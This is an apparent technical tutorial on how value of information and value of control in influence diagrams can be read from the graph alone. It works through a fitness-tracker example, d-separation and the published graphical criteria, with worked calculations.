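# Value of information and value of control in influence diagrams: what the graph alone reveals

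## Influence diagrams, interventions and d-separation

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for a choice, the uncertain facts around it and the decision-maker's goal. Its arrows show what depends on what, and what the decision-maker sees before choosing. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and describe it as a replacement for decision trees, which are awkward to handle and need a separate branch for every combination of events.

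In decision analysis, the value of information is what a decision-maker would gain from knowing a further variable before it chose, and the value of control is what it would gain from controlling that variable. Both assume that the decision-maker always chooses as well as its information allows. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) call a positive value of information an "observation incentive" and a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Calculating the size of either gain requires every probability in the problem, but each has a graphical criterion that uses only the arrows to determine whether the gain could be anything other than zero.

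Analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mathematics to predict what a machine-learning system will do once training has made it good at its objective.

### Nodes and arrows

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, commonly drawn as a square, is a variable that the decision-maker chooses. A chance node, commonly drawn as a circle, is a variable that the decision-maker does not choose, such as the weather or a test result. A utility node, commonly drawn as a diamond, holds a number, and the decision-maker tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers. The arrows may never form a loop, so no variable can be among its own causes, and nobody can observe the result of a decision before making it.

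An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the decision-maker sees the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing. The parents of a decision D, written Pa(D), are its observations, and every other variable is hidden from the decision-maker at that moment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly saw it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds one arrow into Galle's decision. Every question about the value of information concerns whether adding an arrow into D would let the decision-maker do better.

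An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities may depend on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a utility node means that the variable at the tail contributes to utility directly. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) notes that a variable without an arrow into a utility node can still matter a good deal through its effects on other variables.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the assumptions in a causal graph lie in its missing arrows. An arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend directly on X. We can draw firm conclusions from the graph because a missing arrow rules out any direct dependence.

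### The fitness tracker

We use one example throughout, which Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2019. A system recommends a calorie intake to a person who wears a fitness tracker. The right intake depends on how active the person is, which the system cannot observe. It observes the tracker's step count and an estimate of walking distance that another program computes from the step count alone. The tracker's firmware affects how accurate the count is.

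The graph has seven arrows. Activity and firmware point to the step count, which points to the distance estimate. The step count and the estimate point to the decision D. Activity and D point to fitness, the utility node.

That is only a graph. A model also includes rules that specify how each non-decision node depends on its parents. Everitt and colleagues gave no numbers for their example; the simple ones below turn it into a model.

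| Node | Type | Parents | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | chance | none | 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5 |
| Firmware | chance | none | old version, with certainty |
| Step count | chance | activity, firmware | matches activity with probability 0.9 under the old version, always under the new one |
| Distance estimate | chance | step count | matches the step count with probability 0.8 |
| Calorie intake D (0 or 1) | decision | step count, distance estimate | none: left to the decision-maker |
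| Fitness | utility | activity, D | 1 if D matches activity, otherwise 0 |

Very different models can share a graph. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic that must choose between two treatments. In their first model, treatment 0 gives patients the better chance of recovery. Changing one sign in the formula for recovery makes treatment 1 the better choice, but the graph stays the same. A graph therefore can't be expected to show which decision is best, but it can show which variables could matter to the decision-maker, whatever the numbers in the model are.

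### Policies and expected utility

The table has no rule for D. A policy supplies one. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, describe it as the missing function for the decision node: it takes the observations as input and returns a decision, perhaps with some randomness. Write π(d | pa) for the probability that policy π chooses d after seeing the observations pa. With this in place every node has a rule, and the probability of any full outcome is the product of the rules, one factor for each node:

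P(x₁, …, xₙ | π) = π(d | pa) × the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over all the other nodes.

The expected utility of the policy, V(π), is the average of the summed utility nodes under that distribution. An optimal policy maximizes V(π) in the model.

The system in the example sees two binary readings, so there are four possible combinations of readings and 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies. A policy that always recommends 1 is right half the time and has expected utility 0.5. Copying the distance estimate gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, because the estimate matches activity when both of its links are right or both are wrong. Copying the step count gives an expected utility of 0.9.

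The highest expected utility attainable from the two readings together is 0.9, because the best guess is the step count whatever the estimate shows. Both readings are 1 with activity at 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36, and with activity at 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. Given these readings, activity is therefore 1 with probability 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. If the count is 1 and the estimate is 0, the corresponding probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01, which again give 0.9. By symmetry, when the count is 0, activity is 0 with probability 0.9 for either value of the estimate.

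Because the model contains no rule for the decision D, one can add or delete an information link without changing the rest of the model. This makes it fair to compare the best results with and without the link, and the definition of value of information depends on that comparison being fair.

### Hard and soft interventions

Control requires a different operation, called an intervention, which replaces the rule for a variable other than the decision and leaves the other rules as they are. The change can affect the variable's descendants but not its ancestors.

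A hard intervention, which Bareinboim and colleagues call an atomic intervention, fixes a variable at one value and so cuts it off from its parents. A soft intervention replaces the variable's rule with a new one, under which the variable may still depend on its parents. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather-reporting system that illustrates both, though they call both distributional shift. Its temperature readings follow a normal distribution with mean 10°C and standard deviation 5°C. A move to a hotter country is a soft intervention that changes the mean to 20°C and the standard deviation to 4°C. Later the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" regardless of the actual wind, which is a hard intervention.

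Hard interventions are a special case of soft ones, since "always take the value 1" is also a rule. Suppose somebody shakes the tracker until it reads 1 every day. The step count and the estimate then no longer depend on the person's activity, so the system can only guess, and its best expected utility drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If the count instead gets the rule "equal activity exactly", the system can be right every time, and expected utility rises to 1. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2019 that no hard intervention on the step count can ever help in this graph, whereas a soft one can. The value of control therefore allows soft interventions.

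The new rule in a soft intervention may use only the variable's parents in the graph and randomness of its own. A soft intervention on the step count can therefore make it track activity more closely, but cannot make it depend on something unconnected to the tracker. Firmware has no parents, so an intervention on it only chooses the version. Installing the new version also makes the count exact and brings expected utility to 1.

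### When the arrows have to be causal

In an ordinary influence diagram, arcs between chance nodes need not represent causes. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter distinguish information arcs, which point to decisions, from relevance arcs, which point to chance nodes and record only probabilistic dependence. In their example, a bet on a fair coin has a one-half chance of winning whether it is on heads or tails, so an ordinary diagram needs no arc from the bet to the win. Yet on any particular toss, the bet affects whether one wins. Heckerman and Shachter still judge the ordinary diagram adequate for making decisions under uncertainty.

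An influence diagram does not have to be causal to be adequate for analysing the value of information. The value of an observation depends on what the decision-maker can infer from it, and that inference depends on probabilities, regardless of the direction of causation. Two diagrams that give the same probabilities under every policy therefore give each observation the same value. Everitt and colleagues (2021) state that their results on observation do not require a causal diagram.

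The effects of control depend on more than the joint distribution. Suppose one arrow is reversed in the model of the tracker with its old firmware, so that the step count is a fair coin toss and activity matches it with probability 0.9. Every joint probability is unchanged, and copying the count still gives 0.9. But the reversed model implies that shaking the tracker would make the person more active. If the count is set to 1, the reversed model predicts that activity is 1 with probability 0.9, when the true probability stays at 0.5. The reversed model also gets the gain from control wrong. In the true model, an exact step count raises expected utility to 1, but in the reversed model, activity matches the count with probability 0.9 however the count is set, so controlling it gains nothing.

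Everitt and colleagues make the same point with two diagrams of a situation in which the variable X affects utility. One diagram has an arrow from X to utility and the other doesn't, but they agree on all probabilities under every policy. This can happen when X copies the decision, because utility can then be modelled as depending directly on the decision instead. Only the diagram with the arrow correctly gives X a positive value of control. Everitt and colleagues reserve the name "causal influence diagram" for a diagram in which every arrow represents a causal effect. Heckerman and Shachter had earlier used the name in a weaker sense, requiring only that every variable the decision affects be one of its descendants. Both diagrams meet this weaker requirement. Here "causal" has the stronger sense.

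### d-separation

Both criteria require a way to tell from the graph whether one variable can carry information about another. Two variables X and Y are independent given a set of variables Z when learning Y adds nothing about X for anyone who already knows Z, that is, when P(x | y, z) = P(x | z). We can test for this using d-separation, which checks whether Z blocks each path between X and Y, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Whether Z blocks a path depends on the path's middle nodes, where the arrows can form only three patterns.

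In a chain, all the arrows point in the same direction, as in activity → step count → distance estimate. Information passes along the chain until someone observes the middle variable. A person who sees only that the estimate is 1 should assign probability 0.74 to activity being 1. If they also see the step count, the probability becomes 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the count, and the estimate adds no further information about activity.

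A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in step count ← activity → fitness. Suppose the system always recommends 1, so that fitness equals activity. The count then predicts fitness, although neither affects the other: the probability that fitness is 1 is 0.9 after a reading of 1 and 0.1 after a reading of 0. Observing activity blocks the fork, since the count then provides no further information about fitness.

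Colliders, where two arrows meet head to head, work the opposite way, because observing one opens a path that is otherwise blocked. Consider activity → step count ← firmware, and suppose for this example only that half of all trackers have the new firmware. While the step count is unobserved, the path is blocked and the firmware version gives no information about whether the wearer is active. Once the step count is observed to be 1, the version becomes informative, since activity is certainly 1 under the new firmware but is 1 with probability 0.9 under the old. Observing a descendant of the collider also opens the path, though the effect is weaker in this example. If only the distance estimate is observed and it reads 1, activity is 1 with probability 0.8 under the new firmware and 0.74 under the old.

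A longer path can combine these patterns, as in firmware → step count ← activity → fitness. With nothing observed, the collider at step count blocks the path. Observing step count opens the collider, and the fork at activity is already open because activity is unobserved, so information can flow between firmware and fitness. Observing activity as well blocks the path again, at the fork.

In general, then, a set Z blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

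- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if Z blocks every path between them. Otherwise, X and Y are d-connected given Z.

The step count d-separates activity from the distance estimate, because observing it leaves all four paths between them blocked. It blocks the chain activity → step count → estimate and the path activity → step count → D ← estimate. The other two paths start with activity → fitness ← D and reach the estimate either directly or through the step count. Both are blocked because fitness is an unobserved collider. If fitness is also observed, the path activity → fitness ← D ← estimate opens. For example, if the system copied the estimate, someone who knew the estimate and learned that the recommendation had worked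 could deduce the person's activity.

A theorem connects d-separation to probabilities. In Bareinboim and colleagues' version, if Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. They need not be dependent in all of them, because even variables joined by an arrow can be independent. For example, a step count that matched activity only half the time would be pure noise, even though the graph has an arrow from activity to step count.

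### "Admits", soundness and completeness

The distinction between what holds in every model with a given graph and what holds in at least one also applies to the rest of this report. A graph admits value of information for a variable if the variable has positive value of information in at least one model with that graph. It admits value of control if the same is true of value of control. (The 2021 paper uses "admits", while the 2019 and 2020 papers use "compatible with".) Even if a graph admits one of these, the variable may lack it in a particular model with that graph.

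A graphical criterion uses the arrows in a graph to rule variables out as having no value. It is sound if every variable it rules out has no value in any model with that graph. It is complete if, for every variable it does not rule out, some model with that graph gives the variable positive value.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A criterion that never rules out a variable is sound, and one that rules out every variable is complete because it leaves no cases to check. A criterion with both properties rules out every variable that can be ruled out from the graph alone. D-separation has both properties as a test for independence. This does not settle whether a test for value can have them too, because a decision-maker can learn something true about its utility and still have no reason to choose differently. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues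 proved in 2021 that the criteria for value of information and value of control are both sound and complete. The problem is harder with several decisions, and *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) solves part of it.

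## Value of information and its graphical criterion

To calculate the value of information of a variable X, solve the decision problem twice, once with the link X → D and once without, and subtract one optimal expected utility from the other:

value of information of X = V*(with X → D) − V*(without X → D).

Here V* is the expected utility of an optimal policy. The other links and all the rules in the model stay the same. The formula gives the loss from removing the link if the decision-maker already sees the variable, or the gain from adding the link if the variable is hidden. The result is never negative, because a decision-maker who sees X can always ignore it.

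Each of the two terms uses the policy that is best for its own problem. If the fitness tracker stopped sending the step count, the system would switch to copying the distance estimate, so it would lose only the difference between copying a good reading and copying a worse one.

Value of information is closely related to materiality. In *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, Shachter (2016) calls a variable material if observing it before a decision affects the choice and thereby improves it. Everitt and colleagues made this precise in 2021: an observation is material in a model if removing its link lowers the attainable expected utility. A variable X therefore has positive value of information exactly when it is material in the model that includes the link X → D. An observation can affect a decision without being material. If two calorie intakes were equally good, for example,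 the system could use the distance estimate to choose between them but would gain nothing.

The same subtraction works for several links at once. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, describe a pig breeder whose animals may catch a disease that cuts their expected price from 1,000 to 300 Danish kroner. A vet tests each pig once a month for three months, and after each test the breeder decides whether to pay 100 kroner for an injection. A breeder who remembers every earlier test and injection can expect 729 kroner per pig, while one who knows only the current month's test can expect 727, so keeping records is worth 2 kroner per pig.

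### From the clairvoyant to the graph

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, using the example of a company that bids for a contract without knowing the lowest rival bid. He asked how much the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal that bid. James Matheson applied the idea to influence diagrams in 1990. In such a diagram, adding an arrow from the lowest rival bid to the company's decision represents hiring the clairvoyant.

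Shachter (1999), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, points out that this is convenient for an analyst, who can solve the problem again under different assumptions about who knows what without assessing new probabilities. Shachter converts the two expected utilities into dollars before subtracting, and notes that the difference only approximates the price a person should pay. Paying for information leaves a person poorer in every outcome, which may change how they weigh risks. The values below are in units of utility, so this complication does not arise.

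The graphical test was originally developed to reduce computing time. With a yes-or-no decision and k yes-or-no observations, there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ deterministic policies: 4 for one observation, 16 for two, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. Even an observation that cannot improve the decision multiplies the number of policies to compare. *A Note About Redundancy in Influence Diagrams* (Fagiuoli and Zaffalon, 1998) showed that redundant arrows can make a diagram exponentially slower to solve, and gave a graphical criterion for finding and deleting them. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 1998) gave an algorithm that identifies the observations worth keeping, in time proportional to the size of the graph.

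Lauritzen and Nilsson then gave the definition that Everitt and colleagues adopted. It covers diagrams with several utility nodes and decision-makers who forget what they once knew, and it agrees with Fagiuoli and Zaffalon's criterion for ordinary influence diagrams with a single utility node. All of this work concerned pruning, so it dealt with variables that the decision-maker already observed. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues were equally interested in unobserved variables, because they wanted to know what a system would benefit from finding out.

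### The criterion

Suppose a graph has one decision D and a variable X that is not a descendant of D. The graph admits value of information for X exactly when X is d-connected to a utility downstream of D, given D and the observations other than X.

Write U_D for the set of utility nodes that descend from D. The criterion then rules X out when

X ⊥ U_D | ({D} ∪ Pa(D)) \ {X},

where the backslash means "leaving out". An observation that the criterion rules out is nonrequisite, and so is its information link. Any other observation is requisite. Lauritzen and Nilsson put the idea in words: a nonrequisite observation has no influence on the utilities that the decision can affect, once the other observations are known.

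For a hidden variable X, the test determines whether X would be requisite if the link X → D were added. The link doesn't have to be drawn first, because it can't open a path from X to a downstream utility. If a path goes from X to D by the new link and then follows an arrow out of D, D is the middle of a chain, and conditioning on D blocks the path. If the path instead goes from D back to another parent of D, that parent is an observation in the middle of a chain or fork, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

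The criterion would not be both sound and complete without each of its clauses, as the tracker shows when one of them is missing.

**X is not a descendant of D.** Knowing the person's fitness before recommending an intake would help the system, but a link from fitness to D would create a cycle, so the two models that the definition compares would not both exist. Shachter allows one exception in the 1999 paper, for a descendant that only expresses a constraint on what the decision-maker may choose. This exception is unnecessary, since a utility node can enforce the same constraint by giving forbidden choices a utility too low for them to be chosen.

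**The utility is downstream of D.** Suppose the person's mood also counts as utility and depends only on the weather. It is 1 on a sunny day and 0 on a wet one, and the two are equally likely. The weather is d-connected to mood, so a test that accepted any utility node would wrongly classify the weather as having value of information. But calorie intake affects neither the weather nor the mood. The best attainable total is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 whether or not the system sees the forecast.

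**D is in the conditioning set.** Every observation has an arrow into D, and D leads to a downstream utility, so if D were left out, the path through D would be open and every observation would meet the criterion. The distance estimate shows why this connection is spurious. Suppose the system chooses its intake by copying the estimate, and the step count reads 1. Fitness is then 1 with probability 0.9 if the estimate is 1, and 0.1 if it is 0. The estimate predicts fitness very well, but only because the system acted on it. To choose well, the system has to know how good each intake would be, and for a given intake and step count, the estimate does not change the probability that fitness is 1.

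**The conditioning set includes the other observations.** Without them, the test would make two kinds of error. The distance estimate would pass, because the path estimate ← step count ← activity → fitness is open unless we condition on the step count. Firmware would fail, because the collider at the step count is closed unless we condition on it. Passing the distance estimate would only keep a useless link, but the test would then be incomplete. Failing firmware would rule out a variable that has value in some models, so the test would also be unsound.

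### The variable must not be conditioned on itself

A published version of the criterion is wrong because it omits the words "other than X". In *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, Nielsen and Jensen (1999) set out to characterize the variables that are "required" for a decision, meaning that the optimal choice depends on them in some model with the given graph. Their rule for a variable that bears directly on a relevant utility requires it to be d-connected to that utility given pred(D), the set of everything known before D. The variable comes before D, so it is in pred(D), and the rule therefore conditions on the variable it tests.

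Conditioning on a variable d-separates it from every other variable, because someone who already knows X learns nothing by being told X again. If the rule is taken literally, then, no observation is ever required. Everitt and colleagues show this with a university that predicts new students' grades from their gender and high school. In their graph, the high school affects the quality of a student's education, which affects the grade, so knowing the school helps the prediction. But the school is one of the observations, so it is d-separated from accuracy given the observations, and the literal rule classifies it as not required.

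This looks like a slip in the notation, since Nielsen and Jensen did not apply the rule literally. In one of their examples, a utility depends directly on a variable A that may be seen before the decision, and they correctly conclude that A is required. The formula they give with the rule also conditions on D, which the rule's wording omits. Removing X from the conditioning set and adding D gives the criterion above for a single decision.

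### Testing a graph by hand

Listing every path between two nodes soon becomes tedious. Everitt and colleagues gave a procedure in 2019 that avoids it, by working backwards from the utility. For a variable X that does not descend from D:

1. Mark D and every observation except X.
2. Follow the arrows forwards from D to a utility node. This makes sure that the utility is downstream.
3. From the utility node, move backwards, against the arrows. A route that meets a marked node while moving backwards ends there. At any unmarked node you may turn round and move forwards instead.
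4. When moving forwards, continue through unmarked nodes. On meeting a marked node, turn round and move backwards again, as in step 3.
5. If some route reaches X, the graph admits value of information for X. If no route from any downstream utility reaches it, X has no value in any model with that graph.

In d-separation terms, turning forwards at an unmarked node passes through an open fork, and turning backwards at a marked node passes through a collider that an observation has opened. A route may also reuse edges, which covers colliders that are open only because a descendant is observed. For example, if the system observed the distance estimate but not the step count, a route could run from fitness back to activity, forwards through the step count to the marked estimate, then back through the step count to firmware.

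In the tracker graph, fitness is the only utility node and descends from D, so every search starts there. Four variables are candidates.

To test whether the step count is requisite, we mark D and the distance estimate. Because activity is unmarked, a path can go backwards from fitness to activity and then forwards directly to the step count, so the step count is requisite.

To test the distance estimate, we mark D and the step count. Two routes lead back from fitness. The one to D ends immediately. The other goes back to activity and then forwards to the step count. Because the step count is now marked, the route must turn back there, to activity or to firmware, and the only way forwards from firmware returns to the step count. No route reaches the estimate, so it is nonrequisite.

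Activity and firmware are hidden, so the marked nodes for both are D and the two readings. Activity is one step back from fitness. Firmware is three steps from fitness: back to activity, forwards to the marked step count, and back to firmware. The graph therefore admits value of information for both.

Shachter's Bayes-ball algorithm gets all four answers in one pass, with every observation marked as observed throughout. An imaginary ball starts at the downstream utilities and bounces through the graph. An unobserved chance node sends a ball from a parent to all its children, and a ball from a child to all its parents and children. An observed node stops a ball from a child, but sends a ball from a parent back to all its parents. In the tracker, the ball visits activity, the step count and firmware, but not the distance estimate.

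One pass is enough because whether the ball reaches a node depends only on the nodes along the way, not on whether the node itself is observed. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to unmark each observation in turn to avoid conditioning a variable on itself.

### What the variables are worth in the tracker model

The graph eliminates one of the four candidates. The value of each remaining candidate is the difference between the best expected utility with and without its link, calculated from the numbers in the tracker model.

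| Variable X | Does the graph admit value? | Best when X is seen | Best when X is not seen | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | yes | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Activity | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Firmware | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Distance estimate | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without the step count, the system would have to copy the estimate, which would lower its expected utility by 0.16. If it could observe activity directly, it would always recommend the right intake, so observing activity would add the remaining 0.1.

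Firmware has no value in this model because every tracker has the old version, so the system can work out the version from the model without seeing it. Firmware could have no value even if the version were uncertain. If half the trackers had the new version, which is always accurate, the system would do best to copy the count under both versions. It would be right with probability 0.95 whether or not it could see the version.

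Firmware has value only if the version changes what the system should do with the reading. Suppose that half the trackers are accurate and the other half always reverse the count because of a fault. A reading of 1 is then equally likely to come from an active person with a good tracker and an inactive person with a faulty one, so the system can only guess, and its best expected utility is 0.5. If it also sees the version, it can copy or reverse the count as needed and is always right. Firmware is therefore worth 0.5 in this model, although it has no effect on activity and provides no information about it without the count.

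An example in Shachter's 1998 paper has the same structure. A decision-maker designs an experiment, sees the result, and then takes an action whose benefit depends on an unknown state of the world. The result depends on both the state and the design. The design is a requisite observation for the action, even though it has no bearing on the benefit, because the result is hard to interpret without knowing which experiment produced it.

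Analysts can sometimes rule out a variable like the fixed firmware without a full calculation. Shachter's method lets them flag a node as a deterministic function of its parents, and treats it as known once all its parents are known. A flagged node without parents is a constant, so no open path can begin there, and firmware flagged this way would be irrelevant to fitness. But the arrows alone do not show whether a node is deterministic, so analysts need to know the node's rule to flag it.

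### Value depends on what else is seen

The distance estimate has zero value here because the system already has the step count. Without the step count, adding the estimate would raise the system's best expected utility from 0.5 to 0.74, a gain of 0.24. The graphical criterion also allows the estimate to have value in that case, because with the step count unmarked, a route runs from fitness back to activity and then forwards through the step count to the estimate.

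For the same reason, the values in the table can't be added up. Removing both readings lowers expected utility by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, far more than the sum of their individual values, 0.16 + 0 = 0.16. Each value is calculated with the other reading still available, and the estimate is a fairly good substitute for the count.

A new observation can also make earlier ones redundant. If the system observed activity, the step count would become nonrequisite, because activity would block the only path to it. In the experiment example, the design, the result and some earlier history are initially requisite for the action. Once the decision-maker can observe the state of the world directly, Shachter's algorithm keeps only that observation.

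## Value of control and its graphical criterion

The value of control of a variable X is what the decision-maker would gain if it could choose how X behaves as well as making its own decision. To calculate it, solve the decision problem twice, once with a free choice of soft intervention on X and once as it stands, and subtract:

value of control of X = max V(π, g) − max V(π).

Here g is a new rule for X, and V(π, g) is the expected utility when the decision-maker follows policy π and X follows g. The first maximum is over all pairs (π, g), and the second is over policies alone. Everitt and colleagues gave this definition in 2021.

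The decision-maker chooses π and g together, so its policy can exploit the new rule. The information links are the same in both terms. The value of control is never negative, because g can be the old rule. X can be any variable except D, including one that D affects or a utility node. The definition does not depend on whether the decision-maker can exert the control. Carey and colleagues note that a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it could not cause it.

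### What the new rule may depend on

The distance estimate shows why a soft intervention may use only X's own parents and independent randomness. The estimate's only parent is the step count, which the system already sees, so no new rule for the estimate can give the system new information. If the rule could also depend on the person's activity, the estimate could display it. The system would then always be right, and control of the estimate would be worth 0.1.

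The same trick would work for any observation, even one unrelated to fitness. If the system saw a weather forecast, a new rule could make the forecast depend on whether the wearer had been active. Any observation could then have value of control whenever something useful was hidden from the system, and the graph could no longer rule it out. A rule that depends on non-parents also adds arrows to the graph, and these could form a loop.

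Allowing random rules never raises the maximum, because for any fixed policy the expected utility of a random rule is a weighted average over deterministic rules, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Carey and colleagues therefore get the same value with a definition that leaves out randomness. Trying every deterministic rule is also enough to calculate the value of control. There are two such rules for activity, four for the distance estimate and sixteen for the step count, which has two yes-or-no parents. Each further yes-or-no parent squares the number.

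### The wizard and the value of do

Everitt and colleagues trace value of control to Shachter (1986), *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, which gave an algorithm for finding optimal policies from a diagram without a decision tree. They also credit Shachter with the first graphical condition for value of control, that X must be an ancestor of a utility node. Matheson's 1990 work on influence diagrams covered control as well as clairvoyance. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, treated observation and control as two kinds of intervention on a decision problem and corrected the earlier calculation of the value of control.

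The value of control is the most that a decision-maker should pay a wizard to give an uncertain variable X the best possible distribution. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) use this wizard as the counterpart to Howard's clairvoyant. The wizard must change X without side effects. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. He wanted an intervention on wealth alone, but the wish also affected his family's safety. A soft intervention on X avoids such side effects because it leaves every other variable's rule unchanged.

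Shachter and Heckerman distinguish the value of control from the "value of do", the value of fixing X at its single best value (a hard intervention). In their example, a company must choose its inventory after seeing a forecast but before knowing demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" gains nothing, because the forecast would then carry no information about real demand. The company would rather have a better forecast. If the forecast can take as many values as demand, the best rule for setting it makes it match demand exactly, so controlling the forecast is worth as much as a clairvoyant's report on demand.

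The step count plays the same role in the tracker. No hard intervention on the step count helps the system, but a rule that makes it match activity exactly is worth 0.1, the same as observing activity directly.

Since a hard intervention is a special case of a soft one, the value of control is never less than the value of do. The two are equal if X has no parents, since its rule then has nothing to depend on. They can also be equal when X has parents. In another of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, exposure to a disease affects health only through infection. The best rule is to prevent infection whether or not the person was exposed, so a hard intervention does as well as a soft one.

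### The minimal reduction and the criterion

Shachter's 1986 condition is sound, because an intervention on X can affect only X and its descendants, but it is not complete. The distance estimate is an ancestor of fitness by the path estimate → D → fitness, yet controlling it has no value in any model with this graph, because the path includes an information link that an optimal policy can ignore.

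Everitt and colleagues therefore first remove all nonrequisite information links. They call the resulting graph the minimal reduction, a term they take from Lauritzen and Nilsson. The decision-maker loses nothing from the removal, as the proof of soundness will show. In the tracker graph, only the link from the distance estimate to D is removed, which leaves six arrows.

A graph with one decision D admits value of control for a variable X other than D if and only if the graph's minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may have length zero, so the condition always holds when X is itself a utility node.

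To apply the criterion by hand:

1. Test each observation with the criterion for value of information, and delete its link to D if it is nonrequisite.
2. Start at every utility node and follow the remaining arrows backwards as far as they go. The graph admits value of control for every node on the way except D, and for no others.

The search only follows arrows backward, because an intervention can affect only variables downstream of it. In the tracker graph, the search goes from fitness to activity and D, from D to the step count, and from the step count to activity and firmware. It never reaches the distance estimate, whose only outgoing arrow was the deleted link.

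A variable can lose its link to D and still meet the criterion through another path. If the wearer enjoyed seeing a long distance on the display, the estimate would have an arrow to a second utility node. The estimate would still not help the system choose an intake, but the system would gain from fixing it at 1.

In the full graph of the university's grade predictor, race affects which high school a student attends, and through it education and the grade. Gender has no effect on the grade, so its information link is nonrequisite, and without that link no path leads from gender to accuracy. The graph therefore rules out value of control for gender but allows it for race, high school, education and grade. A positive value for education would not mean that the system gained from better teaching, because it might gain just as much if every student received the same poor education, which would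 make their grades easy to predict.

### What control is worth in the tracker model

Without any control, the system's best expected utility is 0.9.

| Variable X | Path to fitness in the minimal reduction | Best new rule | Best with control | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | activity → fitness | always 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Step count | step count → D → fitness | equal to activity | 1 | 0.1 |
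| Firmware | firmware → step count → D → fitness | always the new version | 1 | 0.1 |
| Distance estimate | none | no rule helps | 0.9 | 0 |

Each of the three interventions has a value of 0.1, and all three together also have a value of 0.1, because any one of them already makes the system right every time.

Controlling the distance estimate has zero value only because the system observes the step count. If the step count were hidden, the estimate would be the only observation and its link would be requisite, so the minimal reduction would keep the path estimate → D → fitness. The system would copy the estimate, with expected utility 0.74. The best new rule would make the estimate equal to the step count, raising expected utility to 0.9. Controlling the estimate would therefore be worth 0.16, the same as observing the step count, because a perfect copy of the count is as good as the count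 itself. It couldn't be worth more, since the estimate's rule isn't allowed to depend on activity.

### Direct control and better information

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues distinguished two reasons to control X, according to whether the path from X to utility passes through D. If the path avoids D, as in activity → fitness, the control is direct. If it passes through D, as in firmware → step count → D → fitness, the reason for control can be to give the decision-maker better information.

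A path through D is not enough to show that information is the reason. Suppose air temperature affects both fitness and the best intake, and the system can see it. There is a path temperature → D → fitness, but temperature provides no information about any hidden variable. Everitt and colleagues therefore also require a path from X to utility that is not directed and is open given D and the observations. Firmware has such a path (firmware → step count ← activity → fitness), but temperature does not. They note that in cases like temperature, there is always another path that avoids D, so the control is direct.

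This classification is based on paths in the graph, which may not show where the gain comes from in a particular model. In the tracker model, control of activity is direct, but an active person is no fitter than an inactive one if both get the right intake. Fixing activity at 0 would therefore work as well as fixing it at 1, and the gain comes entirely from making activity predictable. If being active also added 0.5 to fitness, fixing activity at 1 would be better. It would raise the best expected utility from 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 to 1.5, a gain of 0.35.

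One variable can offer both kinds of control, and they may conflict. Suppose the wearer's pleasure at a step count of 1 adds 2 to utility. With the old rule, the best expected utility is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. An exact step count would raise it to 2, but a count stuck at 1 would raise it to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The value of control is then 0.6, and the decision-maker gets it by fixing the count at 1, which makes the counter uninformative.

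### When observation and control have different values

The two criteria often agree, but not always. The test for value of information adds a link from X to D if there isn't one, and then any open path from X to a downstream utility node counts, whatever the direction of its arrows. The test for value of control adds no link, and only directed paths from X count, but they can lead to any utility node. Everitt and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2019 with two additions to the tracker graph.

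The first is a node for dirty gym clothes, whose only parent is activity. Suppose that, with probability 0.95, the clothes are dirty after exercise and clean otherwise. If the system could observe them, it would do best to follow them whenever they disagreed with the step count, and it would be right with probability 0.95. Observing them is worth 0.05. But no directed path leads from the clothes to fitness, and dirtying them would not make anyone fitter, so controlling them is worth nothing.

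Controlling the clothes, a consequence of activity, can be valuable only if the system sees them and relies on them. The graph then contains the path clothes → D → fitness, and a rule that made the clothes a perfect sign of activity would raise expected utility from 0.95 to 1.

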